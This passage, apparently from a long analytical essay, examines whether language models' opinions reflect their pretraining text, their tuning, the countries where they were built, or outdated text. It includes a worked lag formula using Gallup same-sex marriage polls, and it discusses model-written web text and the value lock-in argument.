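When another model writes the training examples, the process is closer to vertical transmission. A developer who trains a model on WildChat passes on GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers, along with some of the choices OpenAI made when tuning it. The contractors' influence can therefore reach models from companies that never employed them.

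The main argument against giving these teachers most of the credit is that base models may already lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model's stances closely followed those of its left-leaning pretraining text. In the Pew questions, however, base models showed no clear preference for liberals. David Rozado likewise found in 2024 that tuned models scored left of centre on political questionnaires and base models did not, but the base models' answers were too incoherent for him to draw a firm conclusion.

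These findings can be reconciled if tuning amplifies a slight lean that the base model already has. A base model that assigns 55% probability to the liberal answer and 45% to the conservative one will look almost neutral in a survey. If tuning makes it give its most probable answer nearly every time, it will look strongly liberal, even if nobody who tuned it had a political preference. The DPO experiment, in which training strengthened an existing stance more easily than its opposite, is consistent with this.

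Amplification cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning the same base model on WildChat and Alpaca produced different stances. Most plausibly, the corpus gives a model slight leanings on many issues, and the example answers used in fine-tuning then determine whether it expresses them, drops them or stays neutral. How much each contributes probably varies by issue and developer.

The political effects of pretraining text and of the example answers used in tuning are also hard to separate, since both lean left for OLMo 3, the example answers even more heavily. A good experiment would tune two copies of one base model, each with examples from a different group of writers, where the groups disagree about politics but write equally well. If both copies still gave liberal answers to questions their examples did not cover, the pretraining text would be the more likely source.

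## Which countries' values models resemble

Pew's American Trends Panel surveys only Americans, but models learn from text written by people in many countries. Opinions can differ widely between countries. When pollsters asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. In 2023, a tuned model from the American company Anthropic gave the economy a probability of 1.35%.

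### Early tests of American models

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared that model's answers with those of people in different countries on the 2,556 questions of GlobalOpinionQA. Most of the questions came from Pew's international polls and the rest from the World Values Survey. When the prompt named no country, the model's token probabilities were closest to the answers of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

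*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with human populations using the World Values Survey and several psychological tests. On the cognitive tests, GPT most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance fell as cultural distance from these societies increased, with a correlation of −0.70. But GPT's answers to the psychological measures were an outlier among the human data, so it may not have closely resembled even the most similar population.

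Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative survey data. All five models' answers reflected values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the newer models' answers closer to that country's values for 71% to 81% of countries.

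All these models came from American companies, so their values could have come from English text or from the people who tuned them. Anthropic's model had both influences, since its pretraining text was mostly English and North Americans provided most of the human feedback.

### Closeness to a country or to the world average

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of models on 144 opinion questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and territories. They refer to seven models but list eight: three from OpenAI, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, plus Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya 23. Each model gave a percentage for every answer option.

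GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Country rankings were similar for the other models, with high scores for Thailand, Canada, Mongolia and Slovakia, and low ones for Bangladesh and Libya.

The prompt had the models answer from their "understanding of how humans may respond", so their answers are estimates of how a population would answer. GPT-5's high average is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer the same questions for itself.

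A high score for one country can also be misleading. Suppose 60% of people in country A, 50% in country B and 10% in country C think divorce is justifiable. A model that gives the average of the three, 40%, will score 0.8 with A, 0.9 with B and 0.7 with C. It will seem to resemble B most, although nothing in its answer is specific to B.

Liu and colleagues measured how well the average human distribution matches each country and used this as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better. It matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia worse than the average did, despite its high scores with all three. It also did worse than the average for most countries, especially poorer ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. Aya 23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did not beat the average for any country.

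Chile's figure of 0.895 is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 learned Chilean opinions in particular, because someone who knew only the world average could have done better.

Averaging also evens out answers. If everyone in one country says yes and everyone in another says no, the average is an even split, so a model that hedges will tend to be near the average. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) found that ten models, whichever country they came from, gave fairly neutral answers to most of 63 survey questions and progressive answers on some issues, such as social tolerance. This would put a model near the world average but tilt it towards rich, liberal countries. Of the countries in that study, the models' answers were closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

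### How much text a country supplies

A country's share of the text doesn't fully explain how well models match its values. The United States ranks near the top and Myanmar near the bottom, as expected from their shares, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the ranking in their study to the large amount of English and Spanish on the web. But Slovakia and Mongolia also score high, and their languages make up very little of the web's text.

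Liu and colleagues suggest that models learned about Slovakia and Mongolia from regional media or from text in other languages. A simpler explanation is that both publics' values are close to the world average. That average matches them even better than DeepSeek-R1 does, so a model could match them closely without having read any Slovak or Mongolian.

DeepSeek presumably trains on a great deal of Chinese text, yet DeepSeek-R1 scores only 0.817 with China when prompted in English. This is partly because Chinese answers differ from those of most other countries, so any model near the average will match them badly. The English prompt may also matter, because it cues the model to answer as people write in English, even if the model has learned a lot from Chinese writers.

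The gap between a model's score and the baseline is a fairer measure than the score alone because it accounts for how typical each country is. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 does best with rich countries and worst with poor ones. This fits the idea that the amount of text matters, but more of the developers also come from rich countries, and a country's writers can express values that differ from its average.

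Writer skew can occur within a country as well as between countries. If the Egyptians who post online are richer and less religious than other Egyptians, adding more of their text will bring a model closer to them, but not necessarily to the Egyptian public. If other countries have the same skew, even a model trained on equal amounts of text from every country could most resemble the publics of rich, secular countries. None of these studies tests this directly, which would require comparing each country's text with its own survey answers.

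### Models built in China and the United States

The Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, so Chinese models are a good test of how much the developer's country affects a model's values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries.

Haslett and colleagues used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty and care for others. Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers then measured how similar each model's pattern of high and low ratings was to each person's. They first adjusted for anyone's tendency to give high or low ratings throughout, so the result works like a correlation.

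All 20 models resembled Americans more than they resembled Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the difference in similarity was about 0.30, and only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference when the prompt didn't assign the model a nationality.

On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans by substantially more than that, so variation among the Chinese respondents cannot fully explain the models' lean.

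The models' answers to the World Values Survey are closer to Americans' than to Chinese respondents' mainly because of four subjects. Americans and the models consider homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents do, and they consider corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the resemblance to Americans comes from care for others, which Americans and the models rate above every other concern.

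In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and two from DeepSeek, and also found that most favoured the United States when the prompt named no country. However, a comparison with only China and the United States, like Haslett and colleagues', cannot show that a model's values are specifically American. Acceptance of homosexuality and opposition to hitting children would also fit the Netherlands or Germany, which top the list in *LLMs and Cultural Values*.

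Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, that models reflect the country where they were built. They asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 in Chinese, whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. One was that governments should ban unpaid internships. They scored the answers on six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe national cultures, such as acceptance of unequal power. On all six, the American and Chinese models differed in much the same way as Americans and Chinese people do.

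But that comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. Because disagreeing with a statement is scored as the opposite of agreeing with it, this pushes the groups towards opposite ends of each scale, even if they rarely differ. When Negru and colleagues included all the statements, Qwen still fitted Chinese culture, but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek was about as egalitarian as the American models and the most indulgent of the four models, although Hofstede's surveys describe Chinese culture as hierarchical and restrained. Even the direction of the differences is modest evidence, because the study compared only two models from each country.

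*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a Chinese model. But it compares only one model from each country, so the effect of nationality can't be separated from that of other differences between the two products.

The larger comparisons point to something that Chinese and American developers share. One candidate is English text, which makes up about half of the web by estimates that Haslett and colleagues cite. Another is training on the output of American models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, and if so, some American values could have reached DeepSeek's models by vertical transmission. A third is a shared approach to tuning, since training a model to avoid harm rewards concern for others' suffering, which the American respondents rated much higher than the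 Chinese respondents did.

Durmus and colleagues varied how much training on human feedback their model received and found no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled, which is a little evidence against tuning as the source of the resemblance. But this training is a form of preference optimisation, and in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, training on example answers changed models' opinions more than preference optimisation did. Tuning could therefore still matter a great deal.

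### Asking in the country's language

Since language is a cue to who is writing, a question in Chinese should bring out what people tend to say in Chinese.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested where models' opinions come from. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country. If pretraining text determines a model's values, its answers to questions in Danish should resemble those of Danes, even though Danish makes up little of the corpus. If the values come from post-training, which is mostly in English, its answers should stay closer to those of Americans.

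Liu and colleagues found that models' answers align better with a country's values when the questions are in that country's language. The table shows their alignment scores for China and Germany, with the same questions in English or in the country's language, and with or without an instruction to answer as someone from that country.

| Prompt | China, average of eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
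|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Country's language | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Country's language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, changing the language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. For GPT-5, naming the country helped much more than changing the language, and doing both added almost nothing further. Giving the models real national answers to five other questions, in the country's language, raised the averages further, to 0.877 for China and 0.890 for Germany.

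Across ten countries, using the national language improved the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. With no country named, the average gain was largest for Vietnam, at 0.028, and below 0.01 for South Korea, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Spanish is a weak cue to nationality because a question in Spanish could come from any of a dozen or more countries.

A model may also need to know a language well before prompts in that language improve its match with a country's values. A Chinese prompt lowered the smallest Qwen 2.5 model's score with China from 0.719 to 0.706, but raised the largest one's from 0.827 to 0.844. Rystrøm and colleagues found no general link between language ability and matching a country's values. Google's Gemma models matched a country's values better when they were better at its language, but OpenAI's models did not consistently do so. Models that answered repeated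 questions more consistently also tended to match national values better, and this consistency was a better predictor than language ability.

Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit when they translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Its answers in Russian were still closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

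The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an answer can move towards Russian opinion and still be closer to American opinion. Durmus and colleagues looked at which countries' opinions the answers were closest to, while Liu and colleagues looked at whether the answers' similarity to one country's opinions rose.

The studies also differ in what they measured. Durmus and colleagues collected models' default answers, while Liu and colleagues asked models how "humans" might respond. When the question is in Chinese, a model may reasonably interpret "humans" as Chinese people, so its estimate can improve without any change in its default answers.

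Studies that ask models for their own judgements find smaller or less consistent effects. In the World Values Survey part of Haslett and colleagues' study, matching the prompt's language to a person's nationality raised similarity by only 0.042, and giving the model that nationality raised it by 0.038. Both increases are small compared with the 0.30 difference between Americans and Chinese people. Negru and colleagues found a significant difference between English and Chinese in only 4 of 24 combinations of model and cultural dimension, and chance alone would produce about one.

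Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's moral judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The model's judgements varied with the language, but they did not reproduce the moral differences between national populations, and they matched those of WEIRD countries best.

The opinions of people who write in a language seem to influence a tuned model's answers in that language somewhat, but much of the default answer stays the same across languages. That common part could come from English text, from tuning, or from views that writers in many languages share.

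### What a country's people write and what others write about them

When a prompt names a country, the model can also draw on what outsiders have written about its people, such as a British newspaper article about attitudes in Japan.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested prompts in 11 languages and found that naming a country brought models' answers closer to that country's values than using its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt. GPT-5's scores for China and Germany show nearly the same pattern, although the average of Liu and colleagues' eight models does not.

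One explanation is that models rely heavily on English descriptions of other countries. But a model can also use what it learned from Chinese text when it answers in English, and a Chinese prompt would then add little even if Chinese writers were the source. The survey scores are consistent with both explanations.

Models can give inaccurate answers even when the prompt names a country, including a familiar one. Naming the country moved seven of the eight models that Luther and Brown tested closer to the intended culture, but the models had trouble with China and Japan. In a study described by PsyPost, a psychology news site, models estimated the moral concerns of people in named countries and consistently overestimated those of people in Western countries such as the United States and Canada.

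Durmus and colleagues give an example of how such an answer can become a stereotype. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. By default, the model gave that option a probability of 0.8% and favoured "depends on the situation". When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9%. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. Its written explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity.

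## How old text produces a lag, and what shortens or lengthens it

A model's answers can differ from public opinion because of who wrote its training text and when they wrote it. A short formula separates the two effects and converts the text's age in years into percentage points of opinion.

### The lag formula

Let P be the share of the public that holds an opinion on the day someone uses the model, and let r be the yearly change in that share, in percentage points. Take a text that dates from a years before the corpus closed. If the corpus closed c years before the day of use, public support at the time of writing was P − r(a + c). The people who write may differ from the public of their own day by the writer skew, k. With T for the average text age, average support in the corpus is therefore P − r(T + c) + k. If the model's default answers reproduce the shares in its text, it differs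 from the living public by

gap = k − r · (T + c)

A negative gap means that the model supports the opinion less than the public does.

Suppose 60% of adults now accept something, and acceptance has been growing by 1.5 points a year. The training text is 6 years old on average at the model's cutoff, and people use the model 1.5 years later. The average text dates from 7.5 years ago, when 48.75% of the public accepted it, so the lag alone puts the model 11.25 points behind. If writers were 10 points ahead of the public at the time, 58.75% of the text favours acceptance, and the gap is 1.25 points.

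The writers were 10 points ahead of the public, which is 6.7 years of change at 1.5 points a year. Their text is 7.5 years old, so the two effects nearly cancel. On a question where public opinion was not changing, the same skew would put the model 10 points ahead. If the writers had instead matched the public, the same trend would leave the model 11.25 points behind.

In principle, a researcher can separate the effects by plotting the gap against r for many questions. The slope of the line would give the delay, T + c, and its height at r = 0 would give the average skew. This works only if skew is unrelated to trend, which is doubtful because writers may be furthest ahead on the questions where opinion is changing.

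The formula also holds only if opinion changes at a steady rate, since otherwise the average age of the text is not enough to predict its average opinion, and only for models that reproduce the proportions of opinion in their training text. A tuned model that nearly always gives the majority answer would show no lag on most questions, but when the public majority changed on a question, the model would keep giving the old majority's answer for some years.

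### American support for same-sex marriage

Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages (Gallup, 2026). Support rose from 27% in March 1996 to 71% in May 2022, an average of about 1.7 points a year. It was still 71% in 2023, then fell each year to 65% in May 2026.

The table shows the opinion a model would reproduce if all its text came from one date and its writers matched the public. For a delay of 7.5 years, it uses the midpoint between two annual polls.

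| Time between writing and use | Model used in May 2022 (public: 71%) | Model used in May 2026 (public: 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67%, 4 points behind | 69%, 4 points ahead |
| 4 years | 67%, 4 points behind | 71%, 6 points ahead |
| 7.5 years | 57.5%, 13.5 points behind | 65%, no gap |
| 12 years | 44%, 27 points behind | 55%, 10 points behind |

In 2022 each of these models would have been more traditional than the public. By 2026 support had fallen, and the models with a delay of two or four years are less traditional than the public. The model with a delay of 7.5 years matches today's public exactly, but only because its text comes from late 2018, when support was at the same level and rising. If support stays at 65%, a model with that delay will show support 6 points higher than the public's by the end of 2029.

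Real corpora mix text of many ages, and the average date of the text doesn't determine the average opinion in it. If half the text came from May 2010, when support was 44%, and half from May 2022, when it was 71%, the average date would be May 2016, when support was 61%. But average support in the text would be 57.5%.

Sampling error makes the smaller gaps uncertain. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 4 points, and the margin on a difference between two such polls is nearly 6, so the fall from 71% to 65% only just exceeds it. The trend is more convincing than any single comparison, though. The Public Religion Research Institute also found a decline, from 69% in 2022 to 65% in its latest poll, according to Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*.

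The same article reports only 54% support in an Economist/YouGov poll from July 2026. That is 11 points below Gallup, a larger gap than most of the lags in the table. Much of the gap arises because 13% of YouGov's sample chose "not sure", while only 3% of Gallup's had no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 63% in the YouGov poll and 67% in Gallup's. A lag measured with one pollster's question in the past and another's today could therefore be an artefact of the answer options.

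Most of the reversal happened among Republicans. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), Republican support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democratic support stayed at 87%. A model that estimated both parties' opinions from 2022 text would be right about Democrats but overestimate Republican support by 18 points.

Once opinion turns back, r is negative, and the lag from an old corpus adds to the skew from writers who are less traditional than the public, instead of offsetting it. In the illustrative example, a view that was losing 1.5 points a year would leave the model 21.25 points ahead of the public, with 10 points from skew and 11.25 from lag. Something similar may be happening on transgender issues. Gallup found that 46% of Americans considered changing one's gender morally acceptable in 2021 and 38% in 2026. In the latest poll,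 the figure was 51% among college graduates and 26% among people with no more than a high-school education. If graduates write more than their share of the text, the lag and the skew would both make a model less traditional than the public on this question.

### How old the text is

The time since the corpus closed is the easier of the two delays to find out, because many developers announce a cutoff. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) lists cutoffs of August 2024 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and July 2024 for DeepSeek-V3. Hung chose them for a study designed around March 2026, when their text was already more than a year and a half out of date. For models without an announced cutoff, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimates one by testing what a model can answer about recent events.

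The average age of the text is much harder to establish. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly saves copies of web pages. The date of a copy shows when the page was online, but its author may have written it many years earlier. *TiC-LM* (2025), for instance, sorts 2.9 trillion tokens of English web text into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024, so that researchers can test how to keep a model up to date. It sorts the text by the date it was saved, so even the newest collection may contain a good deal of old writing.

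In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a way to detect the effect of old pages on a finished model. For 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, they collected the version online in each month from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well a model predicted its wording. The model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts with the lowest error.

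Three models trained on the Pile best fitted Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the month when the Pile's makers copied Wikipedia. The RedPajama model's corpus included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best fitted articles from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that corpus came from versions older than 2023, because the web crawls had picked up copies of articles that other websites had left unchanged.

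Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses many of them, such as versions of an article that differ in a few sentences or copies that differ only in spacing. The RefinedWeb corpus excludes every page on wikipedia.org, but a model trained on it still best fitted the version of Wikipedia from around January 2020, because the corpus included copies from other sites.

Not all text behaves this way. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test with *New York Times* articles on the Pile models, and prediction error rose in early 2020, when the crawls in that corpus ended. A newspaper publishes new articles without revising its old ones, so the corpus has no outdated versions of the new articles. Forum posts and opinion columns are similar. A corpus contains old opinions mainly because it contains old posts and columns, whether or not duplicates were removed properly.

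van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the Wikipedia test on newer models and compared it with a simpler one based on grammar. They gave base models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", and checked whether a past-tense verb was more likely to come next than a present or future one. The first year for which it was not is the model's implied present.

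| Base model | Corpus closed | Best-fitting Wikipedia | Implied present from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Across 13 models, the Wikipedia date was on average 2.7 years from the cutoff, and the year estimated from verb tense was 0.85 years from it, so van Adrichem and colleagues recommend verb tense for estimating an unknown cutoff. For the age of opinions, though, verb tense is less relevant than the Wikipedia date. People mostly write about a year during or after it, so past-tense verbs probably dominate for every year except the last few, even in a corpus of mostly old text. Verb tense would therefore indicate when the corpus ends, but the lag depends on where its middle is.

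The Wikipedia test comes closer to a typical text age, and it suggests that newer corpora don't necessarily contain fresher text, since OLMo2-7B fits an article version more than five years older than its cutoff. But the test doesn't measure the average age of the text either, because it covers only one encyclopedia and cannot give a date before April 2016. Its estimates are also noisy, with two small Llama 3.2 models that share a cutoff differing by a year and a half. The six years in the worked example are a plausible guess.

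There is better evidence that the effect of old training text grows gradually with its distance from the present, rather than appearing only at the cutoff. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three large web corpora and found that topics, grammar and document length drift further from their starting point over the years. Models got gradually worse at predicting text as the gap between its date and that of their training data grew. Their performance fell more when they were trained on older text and tested on newer text than the reverse, and every model in use has to handle text newer than its training data.

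### The year that a model's facts fit

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (*Set the Clock*, 2024) measured how old models' factual answers are. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, as a question about who holds an annual prize would. They then scored a model's answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answers for each year.

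Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019. Its largest version scored only 17.2 against the answers for 2022. When Zhao and colleagues compared each of its answers with the correct answer from whichever year matched best, the same model scored 55.9. That figure is inflated, because a question with many correct answers gives the model more chances to match one, but many of its wrong answers had clearly once been correct.

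Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five examples, raised Llama 2's score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. After further training on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, it scored 27.9 with no year in the prompt. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages from the training questions, and the gain was no greater for test questions that resembled them. The score against the best-fitting year hardly changed. Llama 2 had therefore learned many of the newer facts in pretraining, and the extra training made it more likely to give the newer answer.

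Such training can move a model in either direction. Training towards 2010 nearly tripled Llama 2's score for that year. Training it on a standard set of questions unrelated to dates also moved its answers towards 2017, presumably because the people who compiled the set used information from about then. A developer who reuses old examples could therefore make a model's answers older by accident.

The easiest year to train towards was 2019, not 2022. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the web did not yet have much text about the latest facts when the corpus was collected.

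### Old facts and old values

These experiments measured facts, and values may behave differently. Everyone who writes about a prize after the ceremony names the same winner, so a model can learn a general rule to prefer the latest answer. But a 2022 essay in favour of divorce does not make a 1995 essay against it false, and other writers in 2022 still opposed divorce. The training that moved Llama 2's answers to 2022 taught it which of several once-correct answers to give. Value questions have no comparable set of correct answers, so a developer would have to decide whether a model should follow current majority opinion.

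Text about a particular dispute can also be much older or newer than the corpus as a whole, because people write about a moral question mostly while they are arguing over it. The US Supreme Court struck down state bans on same-sex marriage in 2015, and arguments about it in English probably cluster in the years before that. If the average such argument dated from May 2015, when support was 60%, a model without writer skew would be 5 points behind the public of 2026, however recent the rest of its corpus was.

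The date a model states can also differ from the date its language implies. van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move 2020s models to other years. Naming a year in the instructions changed the year a model gave when asked for the date in 94.6% of 351 attempts, but changed the present implied by its verb tense in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on examples with altered years made the verb tense match the intended year in only one of eight models. It is an open question whether default opinions behave like the stated date, which is set by tuning and easily changed by a prompt, or like verb tense, which is set by pretraining and changed by almost nothing afterwards. If they resemble verb tense, telling a model today's date will do little to update its opinions.

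### Retraining, fresh text, tuning and web search

Retraining on a new corpus cuts the time since the corpus closed to nearly zero, but it reduces the age of the text much less. In the worked example, using a model six months after its cutoff rather than eighteen would reduce the lag from 11.25 points to 9.75, before adding writer skew. Most of the remaining lag comes from text that was already old when the corpus closed.

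Whether the average age of text rises or falls between corpora depends on how fast people produce new text. If people had written the same amount every year for twelve years, and developers kept all of it, the average age would be six years. A year later it would be six and a half, so even models retrained annually would fall further behind. If the volume grows continuously at a rate of g per year, the average age approaches 1/g years, which is five years for g = 0.2.

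Developers can lower the average age by giving recent text more weight. Suppose a fifth of a corpus is one year old on average and the rest is 7.25 years old, so the overall average is 6 years. Repeating the recent fifth three times in training lowers the average to about 4.6 years and the lag from 11.25 points to 9.1. The Pile, for example, repeats its copy of Wikipedia three times, and the fit of models trained on it peaks sharply at that copy's date. Cheng and colleagues found that in models trained on a version without duplicates, the sharp peak disappeared and the best-fitting date was earlier.

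The order of training may matter too. OLMo2 was pretrained first on general web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. In the second stage, the implied present moved from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one. Counts of years and verb tenses shifted in the same direction between the two sets of text, so the text is the likely cause.

Tuning can shorten the lag by adding more recent human judgements. Suppose these judgements determine 40% of a model's answer to some question and are 1.5 years old when someone uses the model, while the other 60% comes from text that is 7.5 years old. The average lag is then 5.1 years. But the people who do the tuning have their own skew, which partly replaces that of the people who wrote the text. If an earlier model wrote the example answers, tuning passes on that model's lag instead of removing it.

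Web search helps most with population estimates. A model that looks up Gallup's latest results can report 65% support for same-sex marriage, even if its training text is old. It's less clear that search changes default answers. The model may not search when a user asks whether a marriage is wrong, and a search for arguments on the subject will return old pages along with new ones.

### Text written by earlier models

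Language models wrote some recent web text. This text is new, but the opinions in it come from an older corpus.

Let H be the average age of the human text, f the share of the corpus that earlier models wrote, and m the average age of that share. Let L be the age of the opinions in the corpus, leaving writer skew aside. In the human text they are H years old. If the earlier models had the same lag as the new one, the opinions in their text were already L years old when they produced it, and are now m + L years old. The average over the corpus is

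L = (1 − f) · H + f · (m + L)

Moving fL to the left gives (1 − f)L = (1 − f)H + fm, and dividing by 1 − f gives

L = H + f · m / (1 − f)

With f = 0.3, m = 1 and H = 6, L is 6.43 years. Successive models approach that value quickly. If the first one learned only from human text, its opinions are 6 years old, and those of the next three are 6.30, 6.39 and 6.42 years old.

Replacing 30% of the human text with one-year-old model text makes the opinions in the documents slightly older, even though it lowers the documents' average age from 6 years to 4.5.

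This calculation assumes that the earlier models wrote their text as soon as their own corpora closed. If people used those models 1.5 years later on average, as in the first example, m becomes 2.5 and L becomes 7.07 years. Adding the 1.5 years before people use the new model brings the total delay to 8.57 years, compared with 7.5 without model-written text. At 1.5 points a year, the lag grows from 11.25 points to 12.9. Writer skew stays at 10 points because earlier models reproduce it in their text.

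The best available guide to f is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, in which Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl rounds between January 2019 and August 2026. They used pages from before 2022 to help estimate how often the detectors flag human text by mistake. After correcting for such errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Nearly all of this text is recent, so one or two years is a reasonable value for m.

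Model-written text can make up a different share of a training corpus than of web pages, depending on which sites a developer favours. Its share of pages was 27.5% on the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% on the most central ones. Some of those pages may be essays whose grammar a model tidied but whose opinions are entirely the author's own. Others, such as a page for a dog-walking service, have little bearing on opinions about subjects such as divorce. In the other direction, some developers add model-written text on purpose, and giving recent text more weight raises f because the model-written pages are recent.

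The extra lag rises slowly at first and then steeply as f grows. With H = 6 and m = 1, L is 6.3 years at f = 0.24, 7 years at 0.5, 10 years at 0.8 and 15 years at 0.9. If the share of pages kept growing at its present rate, it would reach half in late 2029, when the extra lag would still be rising slowly.

The assumption that earlier models have the same lag could be wrong. If post-training had brought their opinions to within three years of the date of writing, the opinions in their text would be only four years old when the new corpus closed. At f = 0.3, that would lower the average from 6 years to 5.4. So whether model-written text lengthens the lag depends on how much post-training updates the opinions of the models people use to write.

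### The value lock-in argument

So far, public opinion has moved on its own while models trailed behind it, but some researchers worry that models will hold it back. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) called this risk "value-lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that social movements change norms and the words people use for them, but a model trained on a fixed body of text keeps reproducing older, less inclusive views, and the cost of training discourages developers from updating it. The argument about fixed text applies whichever way opinion moves, but the older views are less inclusive only if opinion has since become more inclusive. On same-sex marriage since 2023, a model that is a few years behind would be more inclusive than the public.

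In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) described a feedback loop where models learn beliefs from people, people who read the models' output become more attached to those beliefs, and the next models learn from what these people write. They tested this with simulations in which language models played users, and with records of real conversations with GPT models. In the real conversations, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions and stayed lower.

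The hypothesis predicts that timing, but other things could cause it. A new version can attract different users or different kinds of request, and it may write more uniformly without changing what anyone thinks. The simulations show that the loop can narrow opinion when the simulated users respond strongly to the model, but they don't measure how strongly real people respond. Lower diversity is also different from a lag, since a population could converge on a new opinion as easily as on an old one.

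A small extension of the lag formula gives an idea of how strong the pull would have to be. Suppose outside causes, such as new laws and new generations, would move opinion by r points a year, and models reproduce the opinion of D years ago without any skew. Each year the public also closes a fraction b of the gap between itself and the models. If opinion settles into a steady pace of v points a year, the models are vD points behind, so v = r − bvD, which gives

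v = r / (1 + bD)

With r = 1.5, D = 7.5 and b = 0.05, opinion moves by 1.09 points a year instead of 1.5. If the public closed 20% of the gap each year, it would move by 0.6. Old text slows change in this model but never stops it, because its pull grows only when the public moves away from it. Opinion would stop moving only if the outside causes of change also disappeared, which could happen if people came to rely on language models instead of the teachers, friends and campaigners who now change their minds.

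## Which period's opinions models reflect

If training on old text makes models' opinions lag behind the public's, their answers should match an earlier survey better than the latest one on questions where opinion has changed. Three studies have compared models' answers with surveys repeated over decades, and their main results seem to disagree. In one, models match the newest survey best. In another, they appear to be 4.5 to 7 years out of date. In the third, the newest survey is the closest match slightly less than half the time.

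### Three waves of the World Values Survey

Besides ranking countries, Liu and colleagues compared models with the fifth, sixth and seventh waves of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2005 to 2022. They used the 75 opinion questions that appear in all three, since including the fourth wave would have left only 48 shared questions. The models again stated a percentage for each answer option, and the prompt did not mention a country or a year.

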